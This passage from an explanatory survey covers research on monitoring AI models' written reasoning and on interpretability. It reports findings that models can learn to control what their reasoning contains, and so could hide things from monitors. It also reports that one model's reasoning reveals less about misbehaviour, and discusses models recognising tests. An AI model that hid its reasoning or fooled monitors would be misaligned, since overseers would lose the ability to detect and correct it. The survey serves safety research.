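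Wang and colleagues also measured how well models can control what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI called models' poor control "good news" and found that control got worse with further training. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both improve it. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of training. A model with good control could hide things in its reasoning, though it doesn't necessarily do so. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, which nobody knew when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

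Training can also make written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models when their reasoning made their final output easier to predict. This helped monitors of three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been affected in this way. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so it doesn't directly train the model to fool one. But reasoning can predict an answer without describing how the model reached it. For example, the schoolbook method for 36 + 59 predicts the answer 95 even if the model computed it another way.

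### How far researchers trust these tools

Researchers who study models' internals disagree about how much they can recover. Miao and Ungar think models already contain the information needed for honest percentages, and that developers only have to correct how models report it. Armstrong and colleagues made a similar claim about correct answers, but their paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests they have become more doubtful. Korznikov and colleagues doubt the standard tests of sparse autoencoders, though they offer their partly random autoencoders as a way to improve those tests.

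Some people also doubt how much written reasoning reveals. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of its model Astra contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The post predicts that monitoring written reasoning will never again be as easy as it is now. It criticises OpenAI for having no promising replacement, and expresses doubt that the other methods OpenAI is investing in will work.

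Anthropic's interpretability team introduces its collected papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by saying that "nobody really knows" how language models work internally. The team hopes to change this. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, has narrower aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he explained that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses problems on which it can measure progress using current models, and prefers simple methods where they work. He cites Anthropic research on whether a model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex techniques.

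Researchers could run a similar test for confidence without a full account of what the network contains. They could give one group of doctors a model's stated percentages and another group a probe's scores, then count how many of the model's mistakes each group catches.
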